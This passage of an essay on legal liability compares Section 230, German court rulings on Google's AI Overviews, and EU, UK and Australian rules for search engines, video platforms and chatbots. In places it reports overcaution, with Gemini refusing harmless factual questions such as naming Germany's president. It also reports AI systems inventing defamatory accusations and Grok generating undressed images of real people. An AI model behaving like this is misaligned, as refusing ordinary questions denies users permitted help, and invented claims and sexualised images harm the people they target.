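A page in the search results was written by someone else, but a sentence from Gemini looks like Google's own. Zeff and Germain designed their test around this difference, choosing questions on which a company might not want to make a statement. Democracy Reporting International argued in 2024 that companies bear more responsibility for what their chatbots produce than for what they rank. A company that acted on this principle would refuse many of the same questions as one that only feared embarrassment.

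Harmless questions can distinguish the two explanations. Responsibility for harm gives Google a reason to refuse bomb-making instructions, and perhaps to be careful about polling hours, but not to refuse to say where Palestine is. A company afraid of an angry headline might well refuse to answer that. In early 2024, the business newsletter Stratechery described Google as timid because it was sensitive to accusations of bias.

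In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's image generation of people after the model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and appeared to avoid depicting white people. Google had announced its election filters two months earlier, though the incident could have made them broader.

Fear of embarrassment doesn't fully explain the differences either. ChatGPT also speaks for its maker, yet it answered the political questions that Gemini refused. By March 2025, Gemini would discuss the relationship between China and Taiwan, one of the most sensitive subjects in world politics, but still refused to name the president of Germany. A company avoiding controversy would have done the opposite, so a crude filter for politicians and elections better explains that refusal.

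## How does American law treat hosting, ranking and writing?

In the United States, the risk of lawsuits gives a company good reason to be more careful with its chatbot than with its search engine. Section 230 shields online services from most claims over what other people wrote, but not from claims over what they wrote themselves. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's answer counts as other people's writing or the company's own.

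### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 grew out of two defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, escaped liability for a defamatory publication. A New York court decided in 1995 that Prodigy was liable because, by deleting some offensive messages from its boards, it had become the publisher of the rest. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all, so its safest course would have been to delete nothing. Congress passed Section 230 the next year partly to overrule that decision (Kozinski, 2008, *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*).

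The main rule, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is a single sentence. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, divides it into three conditions, all of which a company must meet:

1. The company provides an "interactive computer service". Courts read this broadly enough to include websites, search engines and social networks, and Ryan thinks many AI systems qualify too.
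2. The claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker. It does so if it faults the company for showing something, or would require the company to edit or remove it.
3. Another information content provider supplied the information. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a company that shares the responsibility loses the shield for that item.

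A separate clause protects companies that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The main rule often protects removals as well. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit repeated its earlier view that the rule covers decisions "to edit, to remove, or to post" what others wrote. The court's view matters a great deal to technology companies because it is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, stresses that a decision to leave something up is protected as much as a decision to take it down.

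The shield doesn't apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or certain claims about sex trafficking. It also leaves companies responsible for information they developed themselves and for activities unrelated to other people's content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*.

### The Roommates.com test

Many disputes depend on the words "in whole or in part". The leading case concerned Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for rooms. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site broke housing discrimination laws.

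Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's majority opinion, adopted a material contribution test, under which a service "develops" content if it contributes materially to whatever makes the content allegedly unlawful. He rejected a broader reading that included adding to content in any way, because it would cover ordinary search engines and nearly every other website, and the shield would protect nobody. He also rejected a reading limited to writing the whole thing, because it would leave the words "in part" with no purpose.

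Roommates.com lost the shield for its questions, for the profiles it built from the compulsory answers, and for a search system that hid listings based on those answers. It kept the shield for an open text box where users described themselves. Some users wrote there that they wanted white roommates, but the site had not asked for or encouraged such remarks.

One of Kozinski's examples is useful for thinking about AI. A website can correct the spelling in a user's message or shorten it and keep its immunity. But if it removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork", it makes the message libellous and loses that immunity.

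Three judges disagreed with part of the ruling. Judge McKeown wrote that it treated sorting and searching as development and left services "scratching their heads" about where immunity ends. The ruling has not hurt general search engines much, but she was right that the test gives judges a lot of discretion.

A company that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not cover a person's choice of roommate, so Roommates.com won in the end.

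### Videos, links and recommendations

Suppose a teenager copies a dangerous stunt from a YouTube video and gets hurt. Section 230 would normally defeat a claim that YouTube should have removed the video, because the claim would treat YouTube as the publisher of the uploader's work. YouTube's failure to enforce its own rule against such videos wouldn't matter, because Congress wanted services to be able to moderate imperfectly.

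Links in search results are at least as well protected legally. Kozinski wrote that an ordinary search engine does not contribute to anything unlawful when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate". Goldman's collection includes a 2025 Illinois ruling that Google was not the publisher of articles that came up in searches for a man's name, and a 2024 New York ruling that protected Google over an allegedly fraudulent company's advertisement, even though Google was paid to show it.

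A featured snippet is probably protected too, since Google copies it from someone else's page. But shortening a page can change its meaning in the way Kozinski described. If a page listed things not to do when someone has a seizure, and Google showed the list without its heading, Google would be presenting them as things to do. An injured person could then argue that Google itself created the harmful part.

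It is less clear whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The Supreme Court could have decided this in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which the family of a woman killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court ruled that platforms had not aided another Islamic State attack merely by carrying and recommending such material. The family's claim in *Gonzalez* therefore looked likely to fail regardless of Section 230, so the Court sent the case back to the lower court without interpreting the law.

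Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the law protects recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide to the cases, cites two appeals court rulings from 2019 that protected them, one about Facebook suggesting material from Hamas. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a third appeals court denied that protection to TikTok, whose "For You" feed had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. She died after trying it.

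The *Anderson* court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the month before about state laws that restricted how platforms moderate. The *Moody* majority said that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the First Amendment protects such expression. The *Anderson* court reasoned that a feed that is TikTok's own expression can't also be information that someone else provided.

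That argument fits badly with the history of Section 230. Prodigy had also made editorial choices about other people's messages, and Congress passed the statute to protect it. If selecting material always turned it into the platform's own speech, the statute would protect very little. *Moody* was not about Section 230, so the Supreme Court has not endorsed the inference that the *Anderson* court drew from it.

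The *Anderson* court also suggested that TikTok might have kept its protection if the girl had found the video by searching for it. On that view, a platform's protection for the same video can depend on whether the user asked to see it.

### Is generated text somebody else's information?

The argument against protecting chatbots is that Section 230 covers information provided by another person or entity, and nobody else wrote what the chatbot produced. Ryan contrasts AI models, which usually generate original output, with search engines, which retrieve and display extracts from other people's sites. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). At the *Gonzalez* hearing that year, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would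 not protect text written by AI.

The counterargument is that a model only rearranges what others have written. It learned from their text, it may be summarizing their web pages, and it answers a user's request. Section 230 gives this argument some support, because the software providers it can protect include those whose tools "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. A defender could add that a chatbot's empty text box resembles the one for which Roommates.com kept its immunity.

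The part about digesting content addresses only the first of the three conditions, which is who may ask for protection. The company must still show that someone else provided the information. The comparison with the text box has a similar weakness, because Roommates.com displayed what its users typed there, but a chatbot's users do not write its replies.

Brown also considers whether the chatbot itself might count as the other information content provider. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, points out that anyone a chatbot libelled would then have nobody to sue. Jess Miers, also a law professor, rejects the idea because developers control chatbots tightly and the output expresses their "editorial framing". But if tighter control makes a company more clearly the author, working hard to make its chatbot safe may strengthen the case against it, which is close to the problem Prodigy had.

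Kozinski's example of the missing "not" suggests judging an AI Overview by the particular words that caused the harm. If a news site falsely calls someone a thief and the AI Overview accurately repeats the claim, Google can argue that everything unlawful about the claim came from the site. If the site says that the person was cleared and the AI Overview says the person was convicted, the error is Google's. A single AI Overview could contain both kinds of sentence. The laxative dosage guidance that an AI Overview gave a tester would be hard to classify without knowing whether a linked page had given the same advice to the same sort of reader.

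A company has a weaker argument for immunity when its chatbot answers from training alone, because it can't identify a particular page as the source. The user's part in the answer may matter more. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its reasonable precautions. She expects generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

Congress has considered simpler solutions. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether, but their bill did not become law. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion, partly because small companies might abandon useful products rather than risk being sued. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability law, which covers defective goods.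 The bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

### What courts have ruled about AI

No court ruling seems to have settled whether Section 230 protects a general-purpose chatbot's answers. The AI rulings that interpret Section 230 mostly concern systems that work on other people's material, and Crowell & Moring's guide groups those rulings by what the AI did.

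In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its statutory protection when it moderates posts with AI. The ruling is unsurprising because the statute already protects moderation by people.

The same court was less generous to Meta in two cases about advertising, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026). In the first, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, had sued over fraudulent ads that used his likeness. In both cases, the court considered whether Meta's tools had merely carried the advertisers' material or improved it enough to make Meta a contributor. It treated this as a question of fact and set no fixed rule. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) takes the two decisions as evidence of a trend in which judges are more reluctant to dismiss a case early when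 the plaintiff says AI contributed to the unlawful content. Blavin is one of the platforms' lawyers in the addiction litigation, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger to them.

Chatbot cases have mostly depended on law other than Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers chatbot characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The companies asked for dismissal under the First Amendment rather than Section 230. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

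OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in the same month as the *Garcia* ruling. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host, but the journalist who received it didn't believe it. The court ruled on ordinary defamation grounds, including ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes and the lack of any harm to Walters.

Google has been less successful so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She said that the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents. Claims Journal's account of her 36-page decision doesn't mention Section 230, so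 the ruling is poor evidence that she considered and rejected that protection. It does show that Google may have to defend what its chatbot writes in court.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Chatbots often give unreliable accounts of how they work, so the claim will need better support.

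Google did much better in September 2026, in a case about other people's apps. Customers had sued over "pig butchering" apps in its Play store, which criminals use to win victims' trust and then take their money through fake cryptocurrency investments. A federal judge in California found that Section 230 barred the suit, though the plaintiffs may revise it and try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over Google's own advertising of the store as safe, but that failed.

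Outside developers made the apps, whereas Google's model wrote the statements in Starbuck's case. But running an app store doesn't guarantee protection. In August 2025, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against EZ Lynk, whose store offered software for disabling cars' pollution controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the software's makers, and the court considered this enough to count as a material contribution. Goldman worries that the reasoning could apply to any app store that helps developers make their apps compatible.

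### The addiction cases

Plaintiffs have also found a way around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

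According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta replied that the woman was addicted to what other people had posted, which Section 230 covers. The objection has some force, since autoplay wouldn't addict anyone if the videos were dull. But a platform can switch autoplay off without removing any videos, so a duty to do so wouldn't require censorship. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July.

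More than 3,000 similar claims are in federal court, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), though The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) puts the number at 2,400. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 blocked only some of the claims, and Meta and TikTok appealed immediately.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed those appeals as premature. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company with an immunity from suit can appeal immediately, because the immunity is meant to spare it a trial, while a company with a defence can appeal after the trial. The court noted that Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws but not in this one, and that another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016. It also declined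 to pause a trial of several states' claims against Meta, with opening arguments due on 18 August.

The ruling didn't decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design, but it makes the law's protection more expensive to use. If a trial judge wrongly denies a service that protection, the service may now have to pay for the whole case before an appeals court will correct the mistake. The EFF, a digital rights group, expects services to remove more lawful speech as a result, and thinks small ones will suffer most. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Both have a point about cost, and Kozinski himself warned in 2008 of websites dying by "ten thousand duck-bites". But companies can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case early, as Google successfully did a month later in the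 case over the scam apps.

### Mushrooms and a manual for murder

Even without Section 230, somebody who sues over dangerous information needs a legal claim, and the First Amendment limits which claims courts can allow. Two cases about books illustrate many of the limits on such claims.

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they consulted the book, ate wild mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The judges feared that such a duty would lead publishers to print less.

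A chatbot's developer can't rely on all of that ruling. Putnam had not written the book, so the ruling offers little guidance on what an author owes to readers. The court also distinguished earlier cases about faulty aviation charts, because pilots use charts more like an instrument than a book, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A chatbot is closer to an instrument when it identifies a mushroom from a photograph than when it explains, as an encyclopedia would, how poisonous mushrooms differ from edible ones.

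*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing. A man who followed much of its advice killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, which argued that the First Amendment protected the book because the Supreme Court allows punishment for advocating crime only when the advocacy is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead because detailed instructions given in order to help a murderer are more than advocacy. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

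Paladin had taken the unusual step of conceding, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals. Google forbids people to use Gemini for crime and trains the model accordingly, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that Google had the same intent. This gives Google considerable protection when Gemini provides general information about explosives or drugs, much of which is in books that a library could lend without legal risk.

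However, users can tell a chatbot things about themselves that a publisher can't know. If a user says he wants to poison his wife and then asks about doses, and the chatbot answers, the company will find it harder to call the answer general information. The law therefore gives Google a good reason to make Gemini take stated intentions into account, but a much weaker reason to make it avoid whole subjects. All of this assumes that courts will treat a chatbot's output as speech, which the judge in *Garcia* was not ready to do.

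### How much does liability explain?

Liability explains Gemini's caution fairly well. Someone harmed by one of Gemini's answers may have a claim that Section 230 doesn't block, while a user whose question it refuses has no obvious claim. Refusing is therefore legally safer, even when the answer would probably have been fine. In Search, Section 230 doesn't favor either listing or removing a page, because it protects Google in both cases.

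The explanation works less well for the rest of Google's products:

| What Google does | Protection under Section 230 | Google's rules | Does liability explain them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists web pages | Strong | Loosest | It permits them |
| Hosts videos | Strong | Much stricter than for web pages | No |
| Shows advertisers' ads | Usually strong | Strictest on weapons and drugs | No |
| Quotes featured snippets | Probably strong | Stricter than for web pages | No |
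| Writes AI Overviews | Doubtful where Google adds the error | Apparently much the same as for snippets | In part |
| Writes Gemini's answers | Probably none | Strict | Largely |

American law is least able to explain why YouTube has stricter rules than Search. Section 230 protects Google equally when it hosts a video of someone eating detergent and when it links to a page with the same content, and it protects the decision to remove the video or the link. It allowed YouTube to adopt stricter rules without the liability Prodigy faced for moderating, but it gave Google the same freedom in Search. Pressure from advertisers, shootings and the pandemic preceded many of YouTube's rules and are more likely explanations for the difference.

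Since *Anderson*, YouTube has run a greater legal risk than Search because it recommends videos, and the Los Angeles verdict adds to that risk. But this doesn't explain why YouTube banned the Tide Pod videos in 2018, when courts were still protecting recommendations. The Los Angeles jury also blamed the design of the platform, which YouTube can't fix by deleting dangerous videos.

Copyright law threatens search engines because Section 230 doesn't protect them from intellectual property claims. A separate 1998 statute protects them from copyright damages if, among other conditions, they promptly remove links after a valid complaint. Google removes links for infringement on a vast scale, but it still links to pages about drugs and explosives, though it could remove those links just as easily. Search therefore seems to be open partly because of the law, and Google might list far less if every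 injured person could sue over a link.

Liability also doesn't explain some of Gemini's refusals. Nobody could have won damages over a correct answer from Gemini about who was president of Germany or where Palestine was. ChatGPT was subject to the same American law and answered the political questions.

Meta's chatbot standards fit the explanation surprisingly well. The label Meta required on a false story about a British royal would help in a defamation case, and the ban on recommending treatments avoids injury claims. The exception for demeaning statements about race carried little risk of a defamation suit, because American law generally offers no remedy for insults to so large a group. But if legal risk were the companies' main concern, Meta would hardly have allowed romantic conversations with children, and xAI would not have let Grok publicly post images that undressed strangers.

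Section 230 is an American law, but Google applies most of its harm policies worldwide. Courts in Munich and Berlin have had to classify the same kinds of service without Section 230.

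## How do courts and regulators outside the United States classify the same services?

European judges had to decide how search engines affect people long before they were asked about AI. In 2010, a Spaniard named Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to two notices that the newspaper *La Vanguardia* had printed in 1998. They advertised an auction of property to recover social security debts that he had since settled. Spain's data protection agency let the newspaper keep the notices online because a ministry had ordered it to print them, but told Google to stop listing them in results for his name.

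The Court of Justice of the European Union backed that approach in *Google Spain* (2014), which established the "right to be forgotten". The Court reasoned that a search on a person's name has its own effect on that person, because it gives anyone a structured overview of their life, assembled from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. An old notice in a newspaper archive does little damage until it appears near the top of the search results for a job applicant's name.

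The right has limits. Google must weigh each request against the public's interest in the information, so a politician will find it harder to get a page delisted than a private citizen will. Google has to remove the link only from results for searches on the person's name, so the page can still appear for other queries. In 2019, the Court ruled that EU law does not require Google to delist a page worldwide.

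In this case, the law holds the search engine to a stricter standard than the website that hosts the text. The Court's reasoning also suggests concern about AI Overviews, which write the profile in sentences instead of leaving the reader to assemble it from links.

### When a host becomes liable

For most other unlawful material, European law gives a service the host privilege unless it knows of illegal content and doesn't act quickly. The Digital Services Act (DSA) kept this rule from a 2000 law. It also bars governments from requiring services to monitor all content. Under the DSA, a service doesn't lose the privilege merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, which avoids the problem Prodigy had in New York.

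The privilege is weaker than Section 230 because a complaint can end it. Once someone notifies YouTube of a defamatory video, YouTube takes on risk in Europe by leaving it up, and rarely by removing it. The Court of Justice also limits the privilege to neutral hosts, but it held in 2021 that YouTube doesn't lose the privilege just by automatically indexing and recommending videos.

The DSA protects three kinds of intermediary: those that transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it. Search engines do not fit clearly into any of the three, a problem that *Between Search and Platform* (2026) discusses in its study of how the DSA applies to ChatGPT.

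Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already filled the gap in 2018, when it decided that a search engine has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, and that nobody could use the internet without search engines. Google relied on this rule when two publishers sued it over an AI Overview.

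### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, two Google searches combined the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews for both searches began with "yes". One described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Between them, the overviews contained claims that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, billed for phone calls that never took place and changed its name to avoid being traced.

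The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. When the publisher's lawyer emailed Google on 2 February, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The lawyer used the form, but a search eight days later produced much the same answer. Google later showed a different overview with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

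LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26. It held that the overviews were Google's own content, for three reasons:

1. The overviews did more than list results. They answered the question in their own words, sorted the material under new headings and advised readers what to do. Google chose to offer the AI and controls its algorithms, so it must answer for what the AI writes.
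2. They made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other companies. The court gave this reason the most weight.
3. Applying the old search engine rule would leave a gap in the law. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over claims they had never made, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

The court therefore denied Google the host privilege. It also saw no need to extend the 2018 rule, because people can use the internet well without AI Overviews. Google can't investigate every page it links to, but it can compare its own summary with the pages beneath it. The court left open whether Google must do so before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice.

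Google argued that sensible users know AI makes mistakes and can check the links. The court answered with a rule from German press law, which holds a newspaper responsible for a self-contained claim on its front page even if the article inside corrects it. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court also found no warning in the overviews that they might be unreliable, whereas ChatGPT's warnings had helped OpenAI defend the Walters case in Georgia.

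The second reason is the most persuasive. It resembles Kozinski's example of a website that deletes the word "not", because in both cases the service itself supplies the harmful part. The first reason applies much more broadly. Every summary uses its own words, so even an accurate one would count as Google's statement.

The court also ruled against Google on claims it may not have invented. Some, such as that the publisher couldn't be reached by phone, may have come from customer reviews, but Google lost on those too because it had restated them as its own claims and could not show that they were true. A review site that merely hosted the same complaints would normally have had to act only after receiving a notice.

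The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions, so they did not express anyone's convictions. A company that defends its chatbot's output as speech could have difficulty making that argument in Germany.

### The penalty and the appeal

The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google did not have to pay damages or a fine, but it must pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers lost on two claims. They hadn't disproved one, about working with a debt collector, and the other did not appear in the overviews.

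Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system no longer showed the text. The court disagreed, since Google had made no binding promise and couldn't rule out that the algorithm would produce the claims again. The maker of a language model can't be as sure that a sentence won't reappear as a website owner can be after deleting a page.

Google said on 12 June that it would appeal the German ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* quotes the company as saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews work. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported.

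### Perfume in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin reached what looks like the opposite result (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company argued that Google was infringing its trademarks by helping people find cheap imitations, known in German as "scent twins". When someone asked for scent twins of one of the company's brands, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their shops.

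The published judgment omits the defendant's name, but The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* identifies the defendant as Google. The judgment also uses the German names of Google's two AI features.

The Berlin court rejected the claim. Under EU trademark law, a company infringes a trademark only if the company itself uses the mark, which requires controlling the use and making it part of its own commercial communication. The court held that Google did neither. In its view, a reasonably attentive user would recognize the AI text as a "new search result format" that summarizes other people's pages, and wouldn't think Google was selling perfume. The advertisements that sometimes appeared above the text didn't change the court's conclusion.

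The company also sued under unfair competition law. That claim failed because Google doesn't compete with perfume makers, and the court found no evidence that the AI favoured Google's advertisers.

### How much do the different claims explain?

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the different claims. In Munich, the publisher had to show that Google was responsible for a false and damaging statement. In Berlin, the perfume company had to show that Google was using its brand names commercially. A newspaper that falsely accused the perfume company of fraud would be liable for the accusation, but it wouldn't be using the trademark to sell anything. A single court could therefore have reached both rulings.

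The facts also differed, because Google had invented a connection in the Munich case, while in the Berlin case it summarized web pages that actually compared the perfumes with imitations. The perfume company could sue the sellers of the imitations, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Munich court didn't exist. The Berlin case also didn't address what Google must do after a complaint, because the perfume company had expressly excluded that question.

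The two courts also described the same feature differently, so the claims don't explain everything. The Munich court considered Google responsible because it alone controls the algorithms. The Berlin court found that Google doesn't determine what the text contains, since that depends on which published pages match the query. The Munich court thought readers take an overview as a complete answer, while the Berlin court thought they see a digest of search results and don't expect Google to write anything of its own.

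The Berlin view that readers expect an overview only to repeat what websites say is reasonable when the summary is accurate. When the summary is false, that view arguably makes Google's position worse, because readers will assume that some website made the accusation. Holding Google liable for what it adds, but not for what it relays faithfully, would fit both outcomes, though not all of the Munich court's reasoning.

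Other German decisions tend to agree with the Munich ruling. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accept some form of liability for what a company's AI writes, and describes them as converging. PPC Land reports that a surgeon lost the Frankfurt case because the AI Overview turned out not to be false. The Hamburg case concerned a false claim by Grok about how a campaign group was funded. The Berlin ruling is a partial exception.

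The Munich and Berlin courts can't bind each other, and both were deciding requests for quick, provisional orders. Such cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal there in its own case, so the Hamm case may produce the first authoritative answer.

### How the EU sorts services

Courts classify a service after someone has sued. Under the DSA, the European Commission also classifies the largest services in advance, and their duties depend partly on the category. A very large online platform stores material for its users and spreads it to the public. A very large online search engine searches, in principle, the whole web. Both categories start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list, which in November 2026 included these services:

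| Service | Category | Monthly EU users, as reported by the company |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Platform | 416.6 million |
| Google Search | Search engine | 364 million |
| ChatGPT | Search engine | 159.1 million |
| Bing | Search engine | 119 million |
| X | Platform | 115.1 million |
| Gemini app | Not listed | None given |

Services in both categories must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, and pay for independent audits. Their duties differ most in how they must handle individual items. When YouTube removes a video, the DSA requires it to give the uploader reasons and a way to complain. The DSA does not as clearly require Google to do the same for the owner of a page that Search ranks lower, although courts could decide that some hosting duties apply to search engines too.

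These duties govern how a company makes and enforces its rules but don't specify which lawful content it must remove. The DSA requires a company to publish its rules and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, but it doesn't require Google to have the same rules for YouTube and Search.

### Where do chatbots belong?

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had put a chatbot in either category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to questions partly by searching the web. The DSA's definition supports this reading because it allows a search engine to return results in any format.

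PPC Land (2026) gives OpenAI's deadline for complying with the extra duties as the end of December, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives it as January 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the designation will change ChatGPT's answers.

The category fits only part of what ChatGPT does. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told The Next Web that ChatGPT also resembles an online platform and a publisher of its own content. The Next Web argues that the designation doesn't cover conversations, where users may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. That may understate its reach, because the duty to assess risks includes risks to users' mental well-being, but the Commission will have to decide how far that duty extends to conversations that involve no web search.

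The designation also doesn't determine who is liable for a false answer. The Commission had classed Google Search as a search engine since 2023, but a Munich court still ruled against Google.

Google must assess the risks of AI Overviews and AI Mode under the DSA because they are part of Search, but the Commission hasn't designated the Gemini app. It could do so later if the app has enough users and qualifies as a search engine or a platform.

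### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also sets different standards for search services and services where users share content. A service such as YouTube must use proportionate systems to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content. A search service must minimize the risk that users encounter it. The same two standards apply to protecting children from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament presumably accepted that a search engine can't control the web as tightly as a platform controls its own servers.

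Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. Ofcom, the British regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers AI tools that search several websites, and services where users share chatbots or AI-generated content with each other. The Act therefore covers AI Overviews, and Gemini when it searches the live web. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, searches nothing and can't produce pornography may fall outside it. In February 2026, the government promised to close this gap for illegal content.

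Australia regulates through industry codes, which companies draft and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can accept or reject. In 2023, the Commissioner refused to register the first code for search engines because Microsoft and Google had begun adding generative AI to search while the industry was drafting the code. Under the revised code, search engines must work to keep child abuse material out of their results and to stop their AI features from producing it.

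Newer Australian codes deal with content that is legal for adults. Since December 2025, search engines have had to blur pornographic and very violent images by default and filter results for account holders who are probably children. They may still list pages meant for adults. Separate rules that took effect in March 2026 cover AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. These rules require providers to prevent the chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging children to harm themselves.

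Australia's approach has an advantage over the EU's because its regulator could write a rule for the risk that companion chatbots pose. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide when a general chatbot becomes a companion, and many people use the same chatbot for both homework and company.

### Regulators' action on Grok

Regulators had to apply these categories in January 2026, after Grok made pictures of undressed women and children for X users. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January. Both could act quickly because X was already a regulated platform.

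Regulators had more difficulty acting against Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the standalone service over the creation of illegal images because of the way the Act treats chatbots. Under the DSA, the Commission's powers came from its designation of X, and it has not designated Grok separately. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the decision on ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A company's legal duties for the same model can thus depend on where it offers the model, which gives it some reason to release a risky feature outside its regulated product.

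Other authorities could act without first classifying the service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries into the use of people's photographs. They can do this because their laws apply to anyone who processes personal data, whether through a search engine, a platform or a chatbot. The Court of Justice had relied on the same feature of these laws in *Google Spain*.

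Investigations have been slower than the product changes. X restricted Grok within weeks, but the European Commission had listed no decision on Grok by early November. The €120 million fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for earlier breaches, including some involving advertising records.

### Do these laws require different lines?

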